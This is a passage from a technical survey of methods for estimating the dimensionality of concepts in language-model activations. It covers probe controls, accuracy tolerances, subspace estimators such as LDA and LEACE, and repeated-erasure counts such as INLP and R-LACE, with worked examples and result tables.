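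*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the controls. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best model for the control simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control can only come from the probe. A probing method that seemed highly selective by other tests still scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control. Even when the tags are random, the activations can encode which word is present, which is all the control requires. On this view, the 26 to 256 dimensions in the control column measure how widely a model spreads word identity across dimensions. They are a useful comparison, but they aren't the number of dimensions a probe would need if the activations held no relevant information.

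More recent controls target the shortcut that seems most likely in each task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUC was higher than the second control's by 0.284 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so the probes were detecting more than position.

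### How the tolerance affects the result

Suppose a researcher runs the same sweep on two models and gets these accuracies:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, model A has to reach 0.85 and needs 4 dimensions. Model B has to reach 0.91 and needs 8. Model B appears to spread the concept over twice as many dimensions, yet it does at least as well as model A at every $k$. If both models have to reach 0.88 instead, A needs 8 dimensions and B needs 4. Other rules give other answers:

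| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.10 of its own best | 2 | 4 |
| Within 0.05 of its own best | 4 | 8 |
| Within 0.02 of its own best | 8 | 16 |
| At least 0.80 | 2 | 2 |
| At least 0.88 | 8 | 4 |
| At least 0.92 | Never | 8 |

An accuracy threshold set within a tolerance of each model's best accuracy can be used to measure how many dimensions hold most of what the probe can extract from that model, whereas a fixed threshold can be used to measure how many dimensions a user needs for a given level of performance. Both are reasonable, but only the relative threshold is higher for better models.

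In BERT, a probe needed 4 dimensions to predict part of speech at layer 0, with an accuracy of 0.81, and 7 at layer 8, with an accuracy of 0.88. Hernandez and Andreas describe the information as more spread out in deeper layers. That may be right, but the layer 8 probe also had to reach a higher accuracy, and it may have used some of the extra dimensions to classify words that the layer 0 probe gets wrong.

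A tolerance of 0.05 also allows a probe to fail on rare classes. If the 20 least common tags together make up 4% of the words, a probe can mislabel all of those words and still pass. Averaging accuracy over classes with equal weight would count those mistakes more heavily and probably raise the number of dimensions.

Chance also affects the estimate. On a test set of 1,000 words, an accuracy of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.011. Model A passes the 0.85 mark at $k=4$ by only 0.01, so a different test set could easily have raised its estimate to 8. Because each value of $k$ is twice the last, narrowly missing the mark doubles the estimate. The large control numbers in Hernandez and Andreas's study have the same coarse spacing, so 256 means only that 128 was too few. Repeating the sweep with different random seeds and test samples would show how stable the estimate is, and publishing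 the whole curve lets readers apply their own rule for choosing $k$.

### Linear, quadratic and multilayer probes

Hernandez and Andreas repeated their experiment with a linear classifier in place of the multilayer neural network, keeping the same values of $k$. On part of speech, the linear probe came within 0.01 of the multilayer one in all eight layers. On dependency edges, it scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower. The largest gap was on a control task with arbitrary dependency labels, where the multilayer probe scored 0.55 on ELMo's word vectors and the linear probe scored 0.21. The researchers didn't repeat the search for the smallest $k$, but at the same values of $k$ the linear probe stayed within about 0.05 of its own full-width score on parts of speech and dependency labels. The small values of $k$ for these two tasks therefore don't depend on using a multilayer probe.

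A quadratic probe can predict some labels that a linear probe cannot. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, encoded two values, $a$ and $b$, in 64-dimensional vectors. Each value was either $+1$ or $-1$, and the label was whether they were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, about chance. A quadratic probe, which can also multiply pairs of coordinates, scored 1.000, because the product $ab$ is $+1$ when the values are equal and $-1$ when they differ.

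Sweeping $k$ with either probe on these data would give a decoding dimension of 1. The linear probe is at chance for every $k$, so its accuracy at $k=1$ is already within 0.05 of its best. The quadratic probe separates the two cases perfectly using only the sum $a+b$, because the square of that sum is 4 when the values match and 0 when they differ.

Lee and Kondor then studied subject–verb agreement in three sizes of Pythia. They trained 30 linear probes on the subject and 30 on the verb, and combined the 60 scores in three ways to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The table shows the AUC.

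| Model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-one quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

Agreement depends on whether two things match, so a linear combination of the scores predicts it poorly. The full quadratic probe multiplies every pair of scores and has 1,891 weights. Its AUC on the training data was at least 0.995, which suggests overfitting. The rank-one version multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear term, so it depends on at most three directions in the space of the 60 scores. It did best in all three models.

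A full quadratic probe on the activations themselves, rather than on 60 scores, is impractical for most language models. It has about 296,000 weights even at a width of 768.

Which class of probe to use depends on the purpose of the dimensionality estimate. A linear probe is sensible for building a linear monitor. Testing whether a subspace holds the information in any form requires a more flexible probe, along with a control to check how much that probe memorises.

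### Other ways to choose the dimensions

The number also changes if the researcher doesn't learn the projection from the labels. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether a short text involved ambition. They first reduced the activations to the top principal components computed from unrelated sentences. The table shows the probes' accuracy for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

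| Layer | 20 components | 40 components | 80 components | All 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| 15 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| 32 | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |

At layer 15, a probe given 80 components still scores 11 points below the full-width probe, although a projection learned from the labels would need only one dimension to match that score. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the number of components to check the probe's capacity, and took the results as evidence that the activations carry the concept. In a separate check, they randomised the training labels or the input text, and accuracy fell to about 50%.

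Probes limited to individual neurons need even more dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas removed BERT's coordinates one at a time, always dropping the one that mattered least. To stay within the tolerance on part of speech, they had to keep more than half of the 768 coordinates, compared with at most 10 learned directions. A better search might find a smaller set, so their figure is an upper bound.

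Another shortcut is to train a full linear probe and then cut down its weight matrix, keeping only the $k$ directions with the largest weights. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports 85% accuracy for a probe cut to rank 80 and 99% for one cut to rank 120. This suggests that not every set of labels fits into ten dimensions. But the cut keeps the directions that best preserve the weights, which may differ from those that best preserve accuracy. A probe trained at rank 80 from the start could do better than 85%, so these ranks are also upper bounds on the number of dimensions needed for each accuracy.

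### When one direction seems to be enough

Two studies from 2026 conclude that a concept is one-dimensional, and comparing probes limited to different numbers of dimensions helps to assess their evidence. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied how models distinguish concrete uses of a noun ("the window was broken") from figurative ones ("a window of opportunity"). At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for abstract nouns from the average for concrete ones, and they extracted the main directions shared by these differences. In four models, the first direction alone separated the two uses with an AUC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onwards. The AUC fell when they used two, three or four directions, which they took as further evidence that concreteness lies along a single axis.

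The fall has a simpler explanation. Ghosh and Jiang didn't train a probe on the extra directions. They averaged the projections, which gives every direction equal weight whether or not it helps. Suppose the two groups differ by 2 units along the first direction, with a bell-shaped spread of standard deviation 1. The AUC is then 0.92. Average in a second, unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 2, and the AUC drops to 0.74. A trained probe could give the second direction a weight of zero and stay at 0.92. Their method also leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary, so two informative directions could cancel out. (Extra dimensions can hurt a trained probe too when labelled examples are scarce, but that is a different effect.)

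Their comparison with a classifier trained on all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B is better evidence. On five of six collections of idioms, metaphors and metonyms, the single direction came within 0.04 of the classifier's AUC, although it was not trained on those collections. On one of those five, both scores were poor (0.602 and 0.626). On the sixth collection, the direction scored 0.857 and the classifier 0.963. The classifier was a neural network that used a different layer, so this gap could come from the layer, the curved boundaries or the extra dimensions.

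Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used Qwen3-0.6B, which has a width of 1,024, to compare 200 reasoning questions, mostly mathematical, with 200 fact-recall questions. A single direction separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.00, and so did a full logistic-regression probe. Nabi inferred that the distinction has an "effective" dimensionality of one in these data, reasoning that if the model encoded length, vocabulary and format along separate directions, the full probe would combine them and beat any single direction.

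But the $K-1$ limit also applies to the full probe, so with two classes the full probe is a single direction too. When it combines length, vocabulary and format, it adds three weighted vectors into one. Nabi's first single direction was the full probe's own weight vector, so it ranks the questions in the same order and must have the same AUC, whatever the concept or model.

Nabi's second direction, the difference between the two groups' averages, could have done worse than the full probe, so its perfect score shows that one coordinate is enough to recover the label for these 400 questions. The model may still store the distinction along more than one direction. The probe's direction and the difference between averages had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 and a minimum of about 0.73, an angle of 43 degrees, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. Nabi acknowledges that near-perfect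 classification doesn't identify a unique direction.

The task was also very easy, since a classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no language model, reached an AUC of 0.991. Nabi had matched the two groups for length, which reduced the AUC of a classifier using length alone to 0.66, but mathematical questions still use different words from trivia questions. The single direction may largely reflect vocabulary, as Nabi also notes.

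A more informative test could use the same 400 questions but train a linear probe to predict which of the four datasets, two per group, each question comes from. This probe can use up to three directions, so a sweep over $k = 1$, 2 and 3 could give an estimate of 2 or 3, unless one direction is already enough for a perfect score.

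## Different estimators applied to the same concept

Nabi compared two directions, a probe's weight vector and the difference between two groups' averages. Both come from estimators that build a concept subspace in a single fit, without sweeping over $k$. Researchers have rarely compared these estimators with one another, and they can produce quite different subspaces from the same activations and labels.

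### Five ways to build a subspace

Each activation $x$ has a label from one of $K$ classes. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation in class $k$, $\mu$ the overall average, $p_k$ the share of examples in class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations.

| Estimator | What spans the subspace | Most dimensions it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | The probe's weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_K$ | $K$, or $K-1$ if centred |
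| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | Eigenvectors of $\Sigma_w^{-1}\Sigma_b$ | $K-1$ |
| Class means | $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ | $K$, or $K-1$ if centred |
| Feature–label covariance | Columns $p_k(\mu_k - \mu)$ of a matrix $C$ | $K-1$ |
| LEACE | Image of $P = \Sigma^{1/2}UU^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}$ | $K-1$ |

Logistic regression is the usual linear probe. With $K$ classes, subtracting the average weight vector from each weight vector reduces the maximum number of dimensions they can span to $K-1$ without changing the predictions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) defines concept subspaces from probe weights, and uses a single direction when the label is a number.

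LDA finds directions in which the class means are far apart compared with the spread within each class. $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\Sigma_w$ is the average covariance within a class. The covariance estimator comes from *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022), which used it to remove attributes such as gender from representations. The columns of its matrix sum to zero, so it returns at most $K-1$ dimensions, and they span the same subspace as the centred class means.

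LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. Its inventors, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. (This holds for cross-entropy and every other convex penalty.) An edit that blocks linear probes therefore has to delete every direction in the span of $C$. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

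1. Subtract the overall mean and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This step, called whitening, gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes all correlations.
2. Project onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label. The columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for these directions, which are the span of $\Sigma^{-1/2}C$.
3. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to undo the whitening, and subtract the result from the original activation.

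$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}UU^\top\Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

The rank of this edit equals the rank of $C$, which is also the guarding rank against linear probes. This rank is at most 1 for a yes-or-no label (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*). When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, the rank of the activations fell by 17.

In principle, the rank of $C$ can be lower than $K-1$. If the classes are the 24 hours on the imaginary dial, all 24 class means lie on the floor of the room and the rank is 2. But averages computed from real activations contain sampling noise, so they almost never lie exactly in a plane, and the estimated rank would be 23. Without adjustment, all five estimators therefore tend to return a number that depends on how many classes the researcher defined.

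To get a smaller number, researchers drop the weaker directions. Shao, Ziser and Cohen drop those whose singular values (the strengths of the directions) fall below a chosen fraction of the largest one. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) keeps enough directions to explain 98% of the "cross-variance". In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) use a permutation test on the centred class means of arithmetic concepts such as digits and carries. They shuffle the labels 1,000 times and keep only the directions whose singular values exceed the 99th percentile of the shuffled ones. This is less arbitrary than a fixed percentage, but the count still depends on the amount of data, because a test with more examples can detect weaker directions.

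### Reading a concept and removing it

An example from Belrose and colleagues shows why probe weights and class means point in different directions. Each activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The label $z$ and the coordinate $x_1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independently of each other, and $x_2 = x_1 + z$. The two class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only along $x_2$.

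The best readout of the label is $x_2 - x_1$, which equals $z$ exactly. Logistic regression therefore gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal and opposite weights, although $x_1$ alone carries no information about the label. The weight on $x_1$ cancels the noise in $x_2$. Neuroscientists have the same problem when decoding brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes a standard correction, which is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recordings. In the example above, the correction turns the probe direction (−1, 1) into (0, 1), the direction in which the class means differ.

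The table gives the AUC for predicting the label from what each estimator keeps and from what it leaves behind.

| Estimator | Inside the subspace | AUC inside | Outside the subspace | AUC outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $x_2 - x_1$ | 1 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 0.75 |
| Centred class means | $x_2$ | 0.875 | $x_1$ | 0.5 |
| LEACE | $x_2 - x_1$ | 1 | $x_1$ | 0.5 |

LEACE does well in both respects because it measures the label along one direction and removes it along another. It computes $x_2 - x_1$, as the probe does, but subtracts it from $x_2$ alone. This is called an oblique projection because it doesn't move points at right angles to the subspace. In general, LEACE measures a concept using the same coordinates as LDA and deletes the span of the class-mean differences. LEACE and the covariance estimator therefore return the same subspace and differ only in how they project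 activations onto it.

### Gender and profession in BERT

In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) tested all five estimators on the same data using four scores. Retention and leakage are measured as a probe's accuracy. Purity and interference are the error rates of probes that predict a different concept, from inside the subspace for purity and from outside it for interference. High purity is good, and so is low interference, which means that removing the subspace did little damage to the other concept.

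They used separate data sets to estimate the subspace, train the probes that score it, and test those probes. Earlier erasure studies often estimated the subspace and trained the probes on the same examples, and LEACE by construction has no leakage on the examples used to fit it.

The texts were short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. BERT turned each biography into a single vector. The table shows the results in percent. In the last two columns, gender is the other concept.

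| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity | Profession interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Class means | 99.2 | 58.2 | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
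| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Best case | 99.1 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

Ideally, retention equals the accuracy of a probe on the full activations, though a few subspaces slightly exceed this because smaller probes overfit less. Leakage should ideally be no higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

The subspaces found by logistic regression and LEACE both retained all the gender information that a linear probe can extract from BERT's activations. A new probe still reached 98.7% accuracy after the logistic-regression subspace was removed, but only 58.6% after LEACE's was removed. Gender can therefore be predicted almost perfectly from the logistic-regression direction, and also from what remains without it. A subspace that retains all this information is only one of several that do, so it is a mistake to call it "the" gender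 subspace.

This matters for research on the geometry of concepts. Hernandez and Andreas, for example, learned their noun and verb subspaces by training probes to predict the labels, which selects for retention. Naowarat and colleagues point out that conclusions about the structure of one such subspace may not hold for the others. They recommend also checking leakage before interpreting a subspace.

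High leakage doesn't necessarily mean that a concept takes up many dimensions. Removing one direction from BERT's representations with LEACE leaves a linear probe for gender only about 5 points above guessing. Removing the logistic-regression direction instead leaves more leakage, because the class means differ along another direction. A researcher who tried only the logistic-regression direction could easily conclude that gender is spread widely through BERT.

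The table also matches the algebra in that LEACE has the same retention as LDA for both concepts and the same leakage as the covariance estimator. The class-mean and covariance estimators would span identical subspaces if the means were centred, but their results differ slightly. Removing the class-mean subspace for gender raised the error on profession to 30.5%, compared with 26.5% for covariance and 25.3% with nothing removed. The difference is probably because the study's class-mean formula stacks the raw means, which adds the overall mean as a second direction.

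Profession was harder to isolate than gender. A probe limited to the class-mean subspace for profession predicted gender with 0.8% error, and removing LEACE's profession subspace raised the error on gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. This is probably because some professions have many more women than others, so the average activations for two professions also differ along the gender direction. Removing the logistic-regression subspace caused no similar increase, but it left much of the profession information in place.

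Retention alone can be nearly meaningless when a concept dominates the activations. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on copies of BERT fine-tuned to classify professions, even a random subspace retained as much profession information as the full activations (84.1% accuracy for both).

### Speakers and speech sounds in HuBERT

Their other experiment used HuBERT, a speech model that takes audio rather than text as input and has 768-dimensional activations. The two concepts were phones (speech sounds, in 39 classes) and speaker identity. This experiment tests generalisation more severely than the biographies did, because the subspace was computed from recordings of 40 speakers, while the probes were trained and tested on 40 different speakers. The phones were the same for both groups.

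For phones, LEACE's retention was 82.6%, close to the 87.8% from the full activations, and its leakage was 29.6%, against 7.8% for guessing. For speakers, the full activations gave 79.9%, but retention was only 48.9% and leakage was 54.4%, so there was more usable information about the new speakers outside the "speaker subspace" than inside it. When the researchers estimated the subspace from the same speakers as the probes, leakage fell to the level of guessing and retention came close to its best value. Evidently, the directions that separate one group of 40 people differ from those that separate another.

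The team then estimated the subspace from 1,172 speakers. With that many classes, the $K-1$ limit is higher than the model's width, so they had to choose the number of dimensions themselves. The table shows the results in percent.

| Dimensions | Speaker retention | Speaker leakage | Phone error inside (purity) | Phone error outside (interference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
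| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

At 40 dimensions, the extra speakers helped, but the dimensions outside the subspace still gave nearly 40% accuracy on speakers. Adding dimensions to the subspace captured more speaker information but also brought in more phone information, so there is no obvious number to choose. Retention is within 5 percentage points of its best value at 300 dimensions, but leakage doesn't get that close to its own best value until 500.

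Some loss of purity is unavoidable, because a large enough subspace will contain some information about almost everything. But a probe on the 400-dimensional speaker subspace had a phone error of 44.9%, slightly higher than the 42.3% for a random 40-dimensional subspace. The speaker subspace therefore contains fairly little phone information for its size.

Naowarat and colleagues expect similar difficulties for other concepts with an open-ended list of classes, such as faces or the world's languages. A label like part of speech avoids this problem because its list of classes is fixed. Estimators can still overfit on labels with a fixed list, as LEACE's gender leakage rose to 68.5% in the retrained copies of BERT, where the best case was still 53.5%.

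### Counting probe vectors

Researchers also estimate dimensionality by training many probes for related labels, then counting the weight vectors or calculating the rank of the matrix they form, but both numbers can be misleading.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, by Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, studies a transformer trained on records of Othello games. A linear probe for each of the 64 squares predicts whether the square is empty, holds a piece of the player to move, or holds an opponent's piece. Each probe has three weight vectors, which makes 192 directions in total. But each square needs only two directions by the $K-1$ limit, and the four central squares need only one each because they are never empty. The probes therefore need at most $60 \times 2 + 4 = 124$ dimensions.

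A tensor-product probe reduces the number further by sharing parts between squares. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each of the three states. A linear map turns the activation into a small matrix $B$, and the score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^\top B f_c$$

With a $52 \times 2$ matrix, this probe reached 99% accuracy. Its predictions depend on the activation through only 104 numbers, so the whole board has a decoding dimension of at most 104 at that accuracy. The cut-down weight matrix from the previous section needed 120 dimensions to reach the same accuracy.

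The lower count doesn't show that the model itself shares parts between squares, because tensor-product probes also reached 99% on artificial activations built without shared parts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg made these by giving every pairing of a square and a state its own random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each board. The learned square vectors are better evidence for shared structure. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board, a much higher share than with the artificial activations. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. The team does not claim that the model represents the board in this form.

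The rank of a stack of probes can also be too low. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harmful request, such as employment scams or racial hate. They stacked the weight vectors and computed the singular values $\sigma_i$. Their effective rank is the smallest $m$ for which the first $m$ directions hold a share $\tau$ of the total "energy":

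$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge \tau$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 in all but one layer. They took this as evidence that the harmfulness subspace has a very low rank. They then removed each probe's direction and trained a second set of 55 probes. With these probes, no layer had an effective rank of 1 at the same threshold, but every layer did once $\tau$ was lowered to 0.84. The probes for another model, Qwen2 7B, also reached an effective rank of 1 only at lower thresholds.

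The study's formula doesn't subtract the average weight vector before computing the singular values, which could greatly change the result. Every probe had to separate ten harmful prompts from the same ten safe ones, so all 55 weight vectors are likely to share a large component that distinguishes harmful from safe. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of squared length 0.05, and all these parts are orthogonal. The first direction then holds 95.3% of the energy, so the effective rank is 1 at $\tau = 0.95$, but 44 at $\tau = 0.99$. Subtracting the average vector first removes the shared part, and the effective rank at $\tau = 0.95$ becomes 52.

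The uncentred calculation is a reasonable way to test whether the probes share a general direction for harm. Researchers would need to centre the vectors to find out how many dimensions distinguish one kind of harm from another. Shah and colleagues' result supports a common direction, but there could also be dozens of smaller ones that separate scams from hate speech. The common direction may also partly reflect differences in style between the two sources of prompts. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on the original data, but their combined accuracy averaged only 65% on harmful and safe prompts from other sources.

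## Counting directions by repeated erasure

Naowarat and colleagues found that deleting a trained probe's direction from BERT's activations barely affected how well a new probe could predict gender. The erasure count is the number of such deletions, each using a newly trained probe, needed before no new probe works. Some researchers have read it as the number of dimensions a concept occupies, but a yes-or-no concept can take dozens of deletions even when deleting a single, better-chosen direction would have been enough.

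### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the procedure under the name iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They wanted to stop classifiers from using protected attributes such as gender or race, and measuring dimensions was not the aim. For a label with two classes, it works like this:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the activations. This gives a weight vector $w$.
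2. Remove the component of every activation along $w$, by multiplying the activations by
$$P = I - \frac{ww^\top}{w^\top w}$$
The old classifier now gives every example the same score. The points with $w \cdot x = 0$, where all the activations now lie, are the classifier's nullspace.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.

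Each new weight vector is at right angles to all the earlier ones, so every round removes one more dimension. With more than two classes, a classifier has one weight vector per class, and each round removes the directions of all of them.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a 2014 set of word embeddings with one fixed vector per word. They ran 35 rounds on the 7,500 most "male" words, the 7,500 most "female" words and 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, although a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

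How they made the labels casts doubt on that conclusion. They scored each word by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", then used that score to sort the words into the three groups. A single coordinate determines the label, so the sufficient dimension is 1 by construction. The extra rounds reflect other directions that correlate with that coordinate.

Later researchers used the count itself as a measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026), which estimated a feature's dimensionality as the number of perpendicular probes that could be trained before performance fell to chance. When the count reached the tens, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues took this as evidence that video models spread physical quantities over many directions.

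### Why one direction can be enough

Belrose and colleagues' result implies that deleting the one direction in which the two class averages differ is enough to stop linear probes trained with cross-entropy from recovering a yes-or-no concept.

(Accuracy can be a stricter test. Suppose one class has the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other has 1, 1 and −2. Both average 0, and cross-entropy training gives a weight of zero, but the rule "negative means the first class" is right two-thirds of the time.)

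INLP deletes the probe's weight vector instead, and one round is enough only if that vector is parallel to the difference between the averages. It usually isn't, because training also adjusts the weights to cancel noise. In the earlier example, a model repeats a label in fifty coordinates, each with independent noise. If the noise is equally strong in all fifty, the probe weights them equally, its direction matches the difference between the averages, and the erasure count is 1. If some copies are noisier than others, the probe gives them less weight, the directions differ, and the count goes up. The count therefore doesn't measure how many copies of the label the model keeps, either.

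Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, showed that INLP does not always find the smallest set of directions. For a linear regression with activations $X$ and labels $y$, both centred, it is enough to remove the direction $X^\top y$, the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP's first round instead removes the direction of the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which is generally different. Repeated removal does find the best set if each round removes the direction that has the greatest covariance with the label, as in partial least squares.

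For classification, the team developed R-LACE, which fixes the number of directions in advance and searches for the projection that most reduces the performance of the best linear classifier. They compared it with INLP on BERT's vectors for short biographies, after reducing the vectors to 300 principal components. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Edit | Directions removed | Gender | Profession |
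|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| Always guess the most common class | – | 53.5 | 30.0 |

INLP had to remove a third of the 300 dimensions to match what R-LACE achieved by removing one, and the profession classifier's accuracy fell by seven points as a result. On GloVe, removing one direction was again enough for R-LACE, while INLP had not reduced gender prediction to chance after removing 20. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender from GloVe with more than 90% accuracy, so the one-direction result applies only to linear probes.

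*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reached a similar result by projecting out the difference between the class averages. This single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's effects on the word vectors came after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender.

### The same concept with a count of one or two

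In August 2026, Jin and colleagues proved that INLP's count can change while the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank stay the same. The count therefore need not rise and fall with the true number of dimensions, as it might if INLP were merely inefficient.

They take two independent quantities, $S$ and $N$, each with a bell-shaped distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The label is the sign of $S$, and $N$ is irrelevant to it. The activations have two coordinates:

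$$X_a = (S + aN,\ N)$$

The value of $a$ sets how much of $N$ is mixed into the first coordinate. For any $a$, subtracting $a$ times the second coordinate from the first recovers $S$, so the sufficient dimension is 1. Deleting the first coordinate leaves only $N$, so the guarding rank is also 1, even against nonlinear probes. But if each round fits a linear regression, with or without a ridge penalty, and removes its direction, the erasure count is 1 when $a = 0$ and 2 otherwise.

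For $a = 1$ and no penalty, the steps are:

1. The coordinates $S+N$ and $N$ have variances 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1. The first has a covariance of $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ with the label, and the second has none. The regression weights are
$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} c \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = c\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$
The score is $cS$, and its sign always matches the label.
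2. Removing the direction $(1, -1)$ turns $(S+N,\ N)$ into $(S/2+N,\ S/2+N)$. Every point now lies on a diagonal line, but half of $S$ is still in each coordinate.
3. The remaining quantity, $S/2 + N$, has a variance of 5/4 and a covariance of $c/2$ with the label. A second regression therefore has an $R^2$ of $(c^2/4)/(5/4) = c^2/5$, or about 0.127. Its sign is right about 65% of the time.
4. Removing the diagonal leaves nothing, so the procedure stops with a count of 2, the full width of the space.

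In general, the $R^2$ that remains after the first round is

$$R^2_{\text{res}} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1+a^2)^2}$$

The $R^2$ remaining after the first erasure rises smoothly from zero, peaks at $a = 1$ and falls again, so the exact count can jump from 1 to 2 even when the practical difference is tiny. If a researcher stops once $R^2$ falls below 0.1, the count is 1 at $a = 0.5$, 2 at $a = 1$, and 1 again at $a = 2$. Jin and colleagues accept that a rule based on scores can properly return 1 where the theorem gives 2.

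A second theorem covers probes with several outputs, such as the sine and cosine of an angle in the video study. With $r$ outputs, mixing in the irrelevant quantities raises the number of removed directions from $r$ to $2r$ (from two to four for an angle), while the sufficient dimension and guarding rank stay at $r$.

### Simulations and sampling noise

Jin and colleagues tested how far off the count can be in a simulation with eight independent quantities. The target consisted of the first two, so the sufficient dimension and the guarding rank were both 2. They multiplied the data by random matrices that stretched some directions more than others, then removed one direction per round until no covariance with the target remained. Without stretching, the count was 2. They tested 50 matrices at each of four ratios of greatest to least stretch, from 3 to 1,000, and the count was 8 for every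 matrix.

Their other simulation used the same probe and stopping rule as the video study. The target was a position on a circle, and the data had four coordinates: the two position coordinates, each with noise mixed in, and the two noise terms themselves. A round counted if the probe reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.1 on held-out data and an average error of at most 80 degrees. Each setting had 20 runs, each with 4,000 examples and a limit of eight rounds. The second column shows the $R^2$ that theory predicts for the second probe.

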